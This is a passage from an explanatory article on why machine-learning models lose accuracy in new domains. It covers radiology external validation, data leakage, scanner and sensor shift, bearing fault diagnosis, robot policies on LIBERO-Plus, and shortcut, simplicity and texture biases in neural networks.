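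Researchers have used the same test on many other kinds of data. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), which re-examines what the test measures, lists applications to emotion recognition, licence plates and 15 public collections of brain scans. A high score does not always mean that a model will transfer badly from one dataset to another.

Suppose hospital A prints its name in the corner of every X-ray and hospital B doesn't. A network could then identify the hospital from any X-ray. A pneumonia classifier that ignores the corner would lose no accuracy at B, but one that had learned to use the name as a shortcut might lose a lot. If the hospitals instead differed only in their labelling criteria, no network could tell their images apart, but the classifier would still make more errors at B.

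Measuring a loss of accuracy requires choosing a task, training a model on one dataset and testing it on another. Torralba and Efros also did this, and found that models did well only on the dataset they had been trained on. Several of the collections that Liu and He used come with no particular task, so someone would have to choose one before a loss could be measured.

A high score in the game matters for reweighting, because the domain classifier that estimates importance weights performs the same task with two datasets. If its predictions are nearly certain for every image, reweighting has very little usable source data, even if the difference it detected is unrelated to the diagnosis.

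### Radiology models at other hospitals

Medical researchers use "internal validation" for tests on held-out data from the same source as the training data, and "external validation" for tests on data collected separately. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies that reported both, covering 86 algorithms. Seventy of the algorithms (81%) did worse on external data. The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 of them (49%), and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). The review found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop.

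The external datasets were generally smaller than the ones used for development, so some of the individual changes may be noise. But noise alone should have improved about as many algorithms as it made worse. In *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, Ridley reports that only four algorithms (4.6%) improved by 0.05 or more, while 42 fell by at least that much. Part of this imbalance could come from developers choosing designs that scored well internally by chance. Yu and colleagues also note that publication bias may have affected which studies they could find, and the studies were too varied to combine into one average.

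*Radiology artificial intelligence*, another systematic review, found that performance fell by an average of 6% on external data in the 77 studies where internal and external results could be compared. Individual results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% fall. In *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis*, Musa, Prasad and colleagues (2026) report larger falls, of 10% to 25%, across 50 studies of models tested on unseen populations. However, they included only studies that explicitly addressed differences between populations, and researchers are more likely to write about such differences when they have caused problems. The 6% average is therefore a better guide to a typical radiology model, though individual results vary widely.

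Several meta-analyses from 2026 each pool results for one medical question. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers models that predict whether treatment before surgery has eliminated an oesophageal tumour. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Prostate Cancer Biochemical Recurrence* (Jin, Yuan and Chen, 2026) covers models that predict signs of prostate cancer returning after treatment. The lung figures below are from *Diagnostic accuracy of CT-based radiomics for predicting occult lymph node metastasis*, which covers models that predict hidden spread to the lymph nodes. The lupus figures are from *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*. Many of the models in these analyses use older machine-learning methods instead of deep networks.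 The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition | Internal sensitivity | External sensitivity | Internal specificity | External specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Oesophageal cancer | 0.77 (0.72–0.81) | 0.73 (0.61–0.81) | 0.82 (0.78–0.86) | 0.83 (0.73–0.90) |
| Prostate cancer | 0.80 (0.73–0.86) | 0.82 (0.72–0.91) | 0.83 (0.77–0.89) | 0.83 (0.71–0.92) |
| Lung cancer | 0.85 (0.78–0.90) | 0.72 (0.63–0.80) | 0.78 (0.71–0.84) | 0.75 (0.64–0.83) |
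| Lupus | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.90 (0.77–0.96) | 0.94 (0.91–0.96) | 0.92 (0.83–0.96) |

Only the lung models show a large average loss. Out of 100 patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, these models would miss about 15 in internal validation and 28 in external validation. For the other three conditions, the internal and external averages are close, which looks much better than the result Yu and colleagues reported.

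These averages are weaker evidence, however, than Yu and colleagues' comparison of each algorithm with itself, because the internal and external results come largely from different models. Of the 28 prostate studies, 25 contributed internal results and seven contributed external ones, so only four contributed both. The lupus analysis compares 20 studies that had only internal validation with nine others that had external validation. If more careful research groups are more likely to seek external data, their better models could hide a real loss of accuracy.

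The prostate analysis also shows that a non-significant difference doesn't rule out a real loss of accuracy. The pooled ROC-AUC was 0.86 internally and 0.84 externally, and Jin and colleagues found no significant difference ($P = 0.53$). But their confidence intervals suggest that the true change could be anything from a loss of about 0.08 to a gain of about 0.04. Many of the falls that Yu and colleagues counted would be within that range.

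For a hospital thinking of buying a model, the spread of results matters more than the average. Li and colleagues report prediction intervals, which estimate where the true performance in a similar new study would fall. For sensitivity, the interval was 0.57 to 0.89 in internal validation and 0.34 to 0.93 in external validation. The next hospital might find that the model detects nearly all the patients whose tumours have gone, or only about a third of them. Even this range may not cover hospitals outside China, where 32 of the 33 studies took place. Li and colleagues also rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

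Individual results vary just as much. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a speech model whose ROC-AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on new groups of speakers, and a model based on electrical brain activity whose accuracy rose from 99.7% to 99.9% at another site.

### When the internal score is too high

A model can score lower at a new hospital even if it is just as accurate there, because its internal score may have been too high. The most common cause is having images of the same patient in both the training and test sets.

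Suppose half of hospital A's test images come from patients who also appear in the training set. The pneumonia classifier recognises many of these patients and labels 98% of their images correctly, but it is right on only 86% of images from new patients. Its overall internal accuracy is 92%. At hospital B, where every patient is new, it scores 83%. The apparent loss is nine points, but six of them are the effect of leakage:

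$$92 - 83 = \underbrace{(92 - 86)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{(86 - 83)}_{\text{loss at hospital B}}$$

The two parts need different remedies. Adapting the model to B's scanner might recover some of the last three points, but nothing done at B can recover the other six, because the model never had that accuracy on new patients at A either.

Hospital A could have found the 86% figure by splitting its data into training and test sets by patient instead of by image. Gao's *Exploring Model Generalizability* summarises this rule and a less obvious one, which is to split the data before any oversampling or augmentation. Oversampling copies examples of a rare class so that the network sees them more often. If a developer does this before splitting, copies of the same image can end up in both the training and test sets, even if each patient has only one X-ray.

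Leakage can also make an external score too high, for instance if the "external" collection shares images with the training data. Yu and colleagues therefore advise caution about models that do better on external data than on internal data. An external dataset with unusually easy cases would also inflate the score. Readers can rarely separate these explanations using published scores alone, so it is unclear how much of the 81% figure reflects real losses at other hospitals and how much reflects inflated scores at the first one.

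### Changing only the scanner or sensor

Most external validations change the patients, staff and equipment at the same time. A change of equipment alone could plausibly reduce accuracy. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) points out that a network may have learned to rely on image features that are fainter or missing in images from another scanner.

A model may score lower on one scanner because that scanner was used for sicker patients, so sorting results by scanner doesn't settle how much the scanner itself matters. *A comprehensive framework for multi-class prostate cancer classification using biparametric MRI* tested a network that outlines the prostate on magnetic resonance images. Its Dice score, which measures the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.971 in internal validation and 0.934 at two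 other institutions. At those two institutions, the score was 0.935 for scanners with a magnetic field of 3 tesla and 0.928 for weaker 1.5-tesla scanners. It varied more with the disease, from 0.945 for patients without significant cancer to 0.911 for those with high-risk cancer.

One solution is to compare two networks on the same images. Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, used mammograms from 10,156 women to train and validate networks that classify breast density. They trained one network on images from Hologic machines, another on images from General Electric machines and a third on an equal mix of Hologic, General Electric and Siemens images. They then tested all three on a separate set from each manufacturer and on a mixed set. The gap in accuracy between the Hologic and General Electric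 networks on General Electric images is a better measure of the loss from changing machines than the Hologic network's accuracy alone, because images that were harder to classify would lower the accuracy of both networks. All the women had normal breasts, and the same density-measuring software supplied all the correct answers, so the image sets did not differ in disease or labelling method.

*External Validation of a Previously Developed Deep Learning-based Prostate Lesion Detection Algorithm* used patients who had a prostate scan at another institution and then a second scan at the researchers' own. With the same patients in both sets of scans, differences in age or overall health between two groups of patients can't explain a difference in the model's performance. The comparison is still imperfect because a tumour can grow between scans, and two institutions usually differ in their scanning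 protocols as well as their machines.

Satellite images have the same problem. The European Sentinel-2 satellites record visible light in pixels 10 metres across, while the American Landsat 8 uses pixels 30 metres across. A square field 60 metres across fills 36 Sentinel pixels but four Landsat pixels. A farm track 10 metres wide can be a clear line in the Sentinel image but blend into the surrounding crops in the Landsat image, and enlarging the Landsat image doesn't recover it. The two sensors also respond to slightly different ranges of wavelengths, so the same wheat produces different pixel values.

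A paired test is easier with satellites than with hospitals, because two satellites can photograph the same fields. If they do so within a day or so of each other, the crop and its correct label are the same in both images, and most of the difference in a network's accuracy comes from the sensor, though cloud, haze and the angle of the sun may also have changed. The internal score needs the same care as in medicine, because neighbouring patches of land often belong to one field. A random split of patches can put that field in both the training and test sets, just as a random split of X-rays can put one patient in both. Assigning each region entirely to one set avoids this.

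## Accuracy losses under new operating conditions in machines and robots

When an operator increases a pump's speed or load, its vibration signal changes, even though the pump, the sensor and any damage are the same as before. A network that diagnoses faults from that signal is then working with data from a new domain. A robot has a similar problem when someone nudges its camera, because the images change.

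### What speed, load and sensor position change

Most research on vibration concerns rolling bearings, in which balls or rollers run between an inner and an outer ring. If the outer ring has a pit, each passing ball strikes it, and a sensor on the housing records a regular series of small impacts. The network has to identify from this signal which part, if any, is damaged.

The rate of the impacts depends on the speed of the shaft. Suppose a bearing has $n$ balls of diameter $d$ whose centres lie on a circle of diameter $D$, the outer ring stays still and the shaft turns $f$ times a second. If the balls press straight outwards, the impact rates for a pit in each ring are

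$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{n}{2}\,f\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\right), \qquad f_{\text{inner}} = \frac{n}{2}\,f\left(1+\frac{d}{D}\right)$$

In a bearing with eight balls and $d/D = 0.2$, a pit in the outer ring causes 3.2 impacts per turn and one in the inner ring causes 4.8. The inner-ring fault therefore produces 96 impacts a second at 20 turns a second, and the outer-ring fault produces the same number at 30 turns a second. A network trained at the lower speed might learn that 96 impacts a second indicates an inner-ring fault. It would then misdiagnose the outer-ring fault at the higher speed, unless it knew the speed or used other clues in the signal. The employment model without an education column failed in the same way.

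Speed also has a less predictable effect. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* that a fast shaft can excite resonances that never appear at lower speeds.

Load mainly changes the strength of vibration and has less effect on its frequencies, according to *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a network on a gearbox at two steady speeds, then tested it while the gearbox switched between them and a fault appeared partway through. The network diagnosed a broken tooth with 80% accuracy, compared with 100% in the equivalent test with two levels of torque. The tests used a single gearbox, and the torque changed only from 20 to 15 newton-metres.

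Load changes can still cause diagnostic errors. *A Physics-Guided Dual-Sensor Framework for Bearing Fault Diagnosis in PMDC Motor Drives* cites earlier work in which common measures of vibration strength followed operating conditions more closely than they followed early wear. A network that had learned to treat strong vibration as damage could therefore raise an alarm whenever the load increased. In *Towards a Resilience-Oriented Framework for Fault Diagnosis Under Varying Operating Conditions*, Baddou, Dadda and Rzine (2026) trained a model on one condition and tested it on another, in both directions. When the change altered frequencies, the model's confidence fell, so a confidence check could flag the doubtful cases. Errors caused by changes in amplitude were harder to catch because the model made them with high confidence. The loss of accuracy also depended strongly on the direction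 of the change, so a model that does well when moved from slow to fast operation may do poorly when moved from fast to slow.

Moving a sensor changes the path vibration takes through the metal. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-sensor domain adaptation multi-point monitoring network for mechanical fault diagnosis*, attribute the different appearance of the same fault at two mounting points mainly to this change, along with differences between the sensors themselves. In *VeV* (2026), which used vibration to recognise activities rather than faults, accuracy fell to between 25% and 49% when the sensor was moved to a new place on the same crate.

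### New conditions and new machines

Zou and colleagues trained a single large model on ten public bearing datasets. Its input includes the vibration signal, images of the signal's frequencies, and a description of the bearing, speed and load, so it does have the variables that the simpler network lacked. They tested it in three ways:

| What the test data had in common with the training data | Accuracy |
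|---|---:|
| Random split of all ten datasets | 99.4% |
| Same dataset, but a new combination of speed and load | 54–100% |
| New dataset, and so a new machine | 20–63% |

The model's accuracy exceeded 80% on 17 of the 26 new conditions. On new machines, it was below 50% in nine cases out of ten, where random guessing among the five answers would give 20%. The model was better at detecting whether a new machine had any fault, with accuracy between 63% and 91%.

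Zou and colleagues attribute the worst losses under new conditions to extreme speeds and loads. On one dataset, accuracy was 100% at four loads and 54% at the highest. Extremes can't explain all the losses, because the lowest score of all came from the middle of three conditions in the XJTU dataset. XJTU's makers ran different bearings under each condition, so models tested on a new condition were also tested on new bearings.

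With five labelled samples per fault from the new machine under each of up to three operating conditions, accuracy rose from 20% to 96% on the XJTU dataset. It rose only from 28% to 57% on HUST, which covers ten speeds.

*FreqCondNorm* (2026) helps show whether a model fails on a new machine because its representation lacks the necessary information or because the model doesn't use that information well. The model was pretrained on four datasets and tested on a fifth without using labels from it. It reached 82.1% on one bearing dataset, 24.7% on another and 9.9% on a gearbox. Training a simple classifier on the model's representation with labels from the new dataset raised the 24.7% to 73.7%, so the representation contained much of the information needed. The same method raised the gearbox result to only 12.1%. The model had seen no other gearbox, and its representation apparently held little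 that a simple classifier could use.

### When the test reuses a bearing

The 99.4% in the first row of the table has the same weakness as a result measured on a test set that shares patients with the training set. Researchers usually cut a recording of several seconds into many short windows, so a random split puts windows from the same bearing, and even the same recording, in both sets.

*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by training a network once and changing only the test set. Earlier comparisons had also changed the training set, so a lower score could have come from training on fewer bearings. The figures below are ROC-AUC values averaged over the fault types, for networks that used the raw signal. Random guessing would score 0.5.

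| Test data | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bearings not used in training | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Training bearings, in a new condition | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Later part of the training recordings | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On the Paderborn data, the same network looks almost perfect or almost useless depending on which bearings are in the test set. For the last row, Vieira and colleagues tested on the later part of each recording. A random split mixes training and test windows even more closely, which they regard as the most severe form of the problem. The Ottawa figure of 0.90 is low partly because only some of that test set came from bearings used in training, and those bearings had more severe damage than in the training data.

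They also built an artificial example in which the best possible score is known. Each sample has three features that average 0 for a healthy bearing and 1.5 for a faulty one, with random noise of standard deviation 1, plus features that identify its bearing. Without the identity features, the best rule is to average the other three and label the bearing faulty if the result is above 0.75. This is right $\Phi(0.75\sqrt{3}) \approx 90.3\%$ of the time, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the test reused training bearings, a simple classifier scored above 90.3%, which it could only do by using the bearing's identity.

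The middle row of the table applies to much of the research on new operating conditions, because many researchers hold out a speed or load but use the same bearings for training and testing. Of 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, nine split the data this way, eight split it at random and one didn't explain its method. All reported scores of at least 94%. Some of Zou and colleagues' good results on new conditions probably have the same flaw. The Paderborn bearings, for example, ran under every condition. The gains they report from a few labelled samples may also be too high, because those samples and the test data came from the same new dataset.

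Training on more bearings improved scores for new bearings, even when the total number of training samples stayed the same. Replacing the raw signal with its envelope spectrum, which shows how often the impacts repeat, also improved them. On the Paderborn dataset, this second change raised the score for new bearings from 0.54 to 0.77.

### Robots with a moved camera or a new starting pose

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with household objects, where many models now succeed more than 95% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models, changing one condition at a time: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the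 background, the noise in the images or the layout of the objects. The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the models.

| Model | Standard | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
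| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

On average, the ten models lost 62 points for a moved camera and 60 for a new starting pose, compared with 30 for changed lighting and 23 for a changed background. Four of the ten are versions of OpenVLA, so the averages are weighted towards that design.

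A moved camera is harder than a new lamp for a robot's policy, the rule that turns its observations into its next movement. A lamp changes the colours and shadows in the image but leaves every object in the same place. If the camera never moves during training, the policy can learn a fixed conversion from positions in the image to positions on the table, and moving the camera makes that conversion wrong. For example, if someone turns a camera one metre from a cup by five degrees, a policy that still uses the old conversion will reach about $100 \times \tan 5^\circ \approx 9$ centimetres to one side, enough to miss the cup. The image still contains clues to the camera's new position, such as the edge of the table, but nothing in the training required the policy to use them.

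A camera on the robot's wrist avoids part of this problem because its view doesn't depend on where the outside camera is. Removing the wrist camera from OpenVLA-OFT cut its success rate under camera changes from 59.7% to 16.8%. The wrist camera did not give the same protection against a new starting pose, which changes its view because it moves with the gripper.

### What the policies had learned

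Rewording the instruction lowered the models' success rates by only 25 points on average, less than any other change except the background. To test whether this was because the models understood language well, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on the LIBERO tasks that vary the object, and fell substantially only on the long tasks, which have several stages. In most scenes, then, the policy could identify from the image alone which task it had been trained to do there.

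The researchers next asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the original object. The scene was a shortcut feature that predicted the right action in training but not once the target changed.

Moving objects around gave a similar result. Five of the models performed almost as well when Fei and colleagues added distracting objects, but success fell sharply when the team moved the target. The models had evidently learned where the target usually was as much as what it looked like.

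The last test replaced camera images with black frames. With every camera black, success fell to nearly zero, so the models depended on vision. With only the outside camera black, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. Close to the object, the wrist camera supplies much of the information these policies need, and its view changes less when the room lighting changes. This helps explain why these models had small losses under new lighting, while OpenVLA, which has only the outside view, lost 72 points.

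### Later scores on LIBERO-Plus

Newer models do much better when the camera or starting pose changes. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested six released models that all scored between 96.5% and 98.1% on standard LIBERO. Five of them, π0.5, UnifoLM-VLA-0, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM, averaged 55% with a moved camera and 62% with a new starting pose, compared with 28% and 31% for the ten models of 2025. The five averaged 95% under new lighting, so lighting is now close to solved on this benchmark, while camera position and starting pose still cause large losses. Weak points differ between models, with GR00T-N1.7 scoring 64% with a moved camera and 38% with a new starting pose, while FastWAM scored 45% and 72%.

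*E0.5* (2026) reports that a model of the same name scored higher on LIBERO-Plus, with 88.78% overall, 84.37% under camera changes and 83.74% under changes of starting pose. The model trained on 1,777 demonstrations of the standard LIBERO tasks, without altered images or earlier training on other robot data. It scored 98.90% on standard LIBERO, so it lost about ten points on LIBERO-Plus.

E0.5 starts from VGGT-Omega, a network pretrained to recover depth and camera position from ordinary images. A policy needs this information when its camera moves, so the pretraining is a plausible reason for the gain. During robot training, E0.5 also learns to predict the three-dimensional layout of the scene after its next series of movements. Its designers tested the effect of this prediction on RoboTwin, another simulated benchmark, by training on clean scenes and testing on randomised ones. With a single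 3D network, the success rate was 16.4% without geometric prediction, 16.6% when the model reconstructed the current scene and 29.4% when it predicted the future one.

They did not repeat this comparison on LIBERO-Plus, so each choice's contribution there is unknown. On RoboTwin, prediction accounted for only part of the full E0.5 model's accuracy. The full model reached 79.9% on randomised scenes after longer training with altered images, while the same two-network design reached 35.0% without those two additions.

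Pretraining on data from other robots also seems to help, but the number of hours doesn't predict a model's score well. In the comparison in *E0.5*, π0.5 and Spatial Forcing were each pretrained on about 10,000 hours of robot data and scored 84.4% and 71.1% on LIBERO-Plus. StarVLA was pretrained on no robot data and scored 77.8%. Scores from different evaluations are also hard to compare. FastWAM's success rate under camera changes was 16% in that comparison and 45% in the one by Wang and colleagues.

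Memorised positions and tasks remain a problem. On LIBERO-PRO, a harder variant of LIBERO, E0.5 had an average success rate of 55.4%, with about 23% when positions changed and 22% when the task changed. π0.5 scored 21% and 1% under the same two changes.

### Tests on real robots

Simulators simplify friction, contact and cable bending, so E0.5 was also trained on two real robots, a humanoid called Zerith H1 and a pair of AgileX Piper arms. The training used about 200 demonstrations for each of three tasks: placing a computer mouse, packing a charger and clearing rubbish. The easy tests used familiar objects and arrangements, while the hard tests used new mouse positions, unfamiliar chargers with different cables, and more rubbish, some of it new.

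| Model | H1, easy | H1, hard | Piper, easy | Piper, hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| E0.5 | 100.0% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| π0.5 | 76.7% | 46.7% | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| π0.5 without robot pretraining | 70.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 20.0% |

Each figure comes from 30 trials, so 73.3% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. In the hard Piper tests, E0.5 succeeded in only one more trial than π0.5, whereas the results for π0.5 with and without robot pretraining differed by 13 trials. This second comparison is also better evidence about pretraining than the LIBERO-Plus scores, because the two versions of π0.5 share a design and were trained on the same demonstrations.

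Some failures on the real tasks were also only partial, which the success rate doesn't show. On H1's hard rubbish task, π0.5 completed the task in only 20% of trials but put away 70% of the items on average. These tests varied the objects and their arrangement but not the camera or the arm's starting pose, so they can't confirm that E0.5's largest gains in simulation carry over to real robots.

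## Why training on one task rewards unreliable features

The robot policies that reached for the alphabet soup whatever the instruction had learned from scenes that predicted the right action by themselves. Ordinary training tends to produce shortcut features like this one, and the usual argument for why has four premises:

1. Several features of the input predict the label in the training data.
2. Training rewards predicting those labels and nothing else.
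3. Networks favour the features that are easiest to learn.
4. Some of these features stop predicting the label in other domains.

If all four hold, a network can fail in a new domain even though its training went as intended. Most of the disagreement is about how strongly networks favour easy features and whether they also learn the reliable ones.

### Shape and background in numbers

Suppose a network classifies photographs of cows and camels, with equal numbers of each. The animal's shape indicates the right label in 85% of photographs in every domain, since some animals are half hidden. The background, grass for cows and sand for camels, indicates the right label in 95% of the training photographs. The two features are independent given the label, so a cow with an unclear shape is no more likely than any other cow to be standing on sand.

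By Bayes' rule, the evidence from the two features then adds up. Counting evidence for "cow" as positive and evidence for "camel" as negative, the log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid x)}{P(\text{camel}\mid x)} = \pm\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \pm \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx \pm 1.73 \pm 2.94$$

The background's term is larger than the shape's, so the background determines the answer regardless of the shape. The two features disagree in 18.5% of the training photographs, and the background is right in 77% of those, so following the background is the most accurate rule in training.

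| Rule | Training domain | Background uninformative | Background reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Follow the background | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Follow the shape | 85% | 85% | 85% |

More photographs from the same source wouldn't help, because no rule based on these two features does better on that distribution.

Training still rewards learning shape to some extent. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label, so it rewards appropriate confidence as well as right answers. The best rule that uses only the background and the best rule that uses both features are both 95% accurate, but the first has an average loss of 0.20 and the second has 0.14. A well-trained network could therefore learn both features but still give the background too much weight to work well elsewhere.

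### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the NIH Clinical Center. In this data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so the hospital strongly predicted the label. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave a ROC-AUC of 0.861.

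The hospital was also easy to recognise from the images. A network trained to identify it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. This doesn't prove the pneumonia network used information about the hospital, but two other results suggest it did.

The pneumonia network's ROC-AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test images but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on NIH's. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well on that hospital's images, scoring 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH. The pooled score was higher because it also includes comparisons between images from different hospitals, and recognising the hospital is often enough to rank those images correctly.

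Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only the difference in prevalence between the two hospitals. They drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept overall prevalence at 5%. When both hospitals had the same prevalence, the network did about as well on images from a third source, in Indiana, as on new images from the first two. When one hospital had 9% and the other 1%, the network scored higher on the first two hospitals but not on Indiana.

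It is less clear that the shortcut did any harm in Indiana. The network trained on all the available images from both hospitals scored 0.931 internally but 0.815 in Indiana, while the networks each trained on one hospital's images scored only 0.756 and 0.725 there. The shortcut inflated the pooled network's internal score, but that network may still have been the best of the three for Indiana. These comparisons are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images.

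The hospital was also a valid predictor in the pooled data, because patients at Mount Sinai were more likely to have the label. The loss treats evidence about a patient's lungs the same as evidence about where the patient was. Developers add other pressures, such as random crops and colour changes during training, but these help only if they break the link between the shortcut and the label. For example, cropping a photograph of a cow usually leaves some grass in the image, so a model can still use the grass to predict the label.

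### Simplicity bias

In the cow example, the network relied on the background because it was the more accurate feature. A network may also rely on an unreliable feature that is no more accurate than the reliable one, if it is easier to learn. Ordinary training tends to find simple rules, which researchers call simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with images made of two halves, a handwritten digit and a small photograph of a vehicle. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the class. When the researchers randomised the digits after training, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Randomising the vehicles instead made almost no difference. The networks had relied on the digit alone, even though networks of the same kind can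 learn to tell cars from trucks.

This happens partly because learning an easy feature weakens the training signal for a harder one. Each training example changes the network's weights in proportion to the remaining error on that example, which is the gap between 1 and the probability the network gives the right label. Suppose the network starts at 0.5 and learns enough from the digit to reach 0.99. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, so the example now pushes the network towards vehicle features only a fiftieth as strongly. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) analysed it mathematically in *Gradient Starvation*.

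The digit experiment is an extreme case, because the digit was never wrong in training. If an easy feature is wrong for 5% of the examples, those examples keep large errors and continue to push the network to learn something else. It may learn the reliable feature, or it may use quirks of those examples to memorise them. The bias towards simple features does help when the reliable feature is the simpler one, and other researchers had proposed this bias as a reason why networks work well on new data.

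### Shape and texture

Researchers still disagree about whether networks trained on ordinary photographs have a similar preference, and much of the dispute is about texture. Geirhos and colleagues argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) that texture alone could in principle be enough to label ImageNet images, because networks that see only small patches already do well on them. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters across the whole image.) In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested that a network can come to rely on texture more easily than on an outline. An object that fills a 100-by-100-pixel square has 10,000 pixels of surface but only about 400 along its edge.

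Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, gave one of the two answers, it chose the shape about 22% of the time, compared with 96% for people. They then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The share of shape answers rose to about 81%. The original network's preference for texture therefore depended heavily on texture predicting the label in its training data.

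A forced choice between two cues doesn't show how much a network needs either of them. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) describes an experiment that suppressed one feature at a time:

| What the experiment suppressed | How | Performance ResNet-50 kept |
|---|---|---:|
| Texture | Smoothing away surface detail | 80% |
| Overall shape | Shuffling the pieces of a 3-by-3 grid | 83% |
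| Local shape | Shuffling the pieces of a 6-by-6 grid | 28% |

The small pieces in the last row still contain much of the texture, so a network that needed only texture should have performed much better on them. In the same test, people kept 76% of their performance, a ResNet-50 with a modern training procedure kept 62%, and the newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%. The test is good evidence that "texture bias" is the wrong name for ResNet-50's weakness. But ResNet-50 hardly needed the overall shape either, which fits the older claim that it relies on local detail.

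Networks can also be poor at recognizing both shape and texture. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports that five leading networks, shown images with conflicting shape and texture, identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People scored 87% and 56%. The tests differed because the researchers told people which cue to use, but people's shape score was higher than the networks' two scores combined.

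For this reason, *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) proposes measuring shape recognition on its own. Its test uses pairs of images that show different objects but are made from the same pieces, rearranged. A model gets credit only if it recognises both objects, which it can't do from the pieces alone. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, and the scores varied widely. The best models included transformers that had learned from unlabelled images or from images paired with text. The transformer design lets a model relate distant parts of an image directly.

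Researchers disagree about whether CNNs could do the same. Kayyam's position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape* (2026) argues that texture bias comes from the architecture of purely feed-forward CNNs, which process an image in one pass without feedback, and that more data won't fix it. The results with repainted ImageNet pictures count against a strong version of this view, since the same architecture became much more sensitive to shape. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez also found evidence against it. In their study, described in the Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, simple feed-forward networks joined small line fragments into an outline, though this is only one step in recognising an object.

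The largest comparison is a September 2026 study in the journal *iScience* by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues, who tested more than 200 networks of many designs. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories, turning some into black silhouettes, some into patches of texture without an outline, and others into rows of small objects that kept the inner detail but not the usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available.

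Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, calls the gap structural, but also reports that the study's leading explanation is training on large image collections in which texture correlates with label. A survey of existing networks can't separate a structural cause from an effect of the training data if most of the networks learned from similar photographs. It also can't measure how much accuracy they would lose in practice, since few applications involve black silhouettes.

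### Birds on the wrong background

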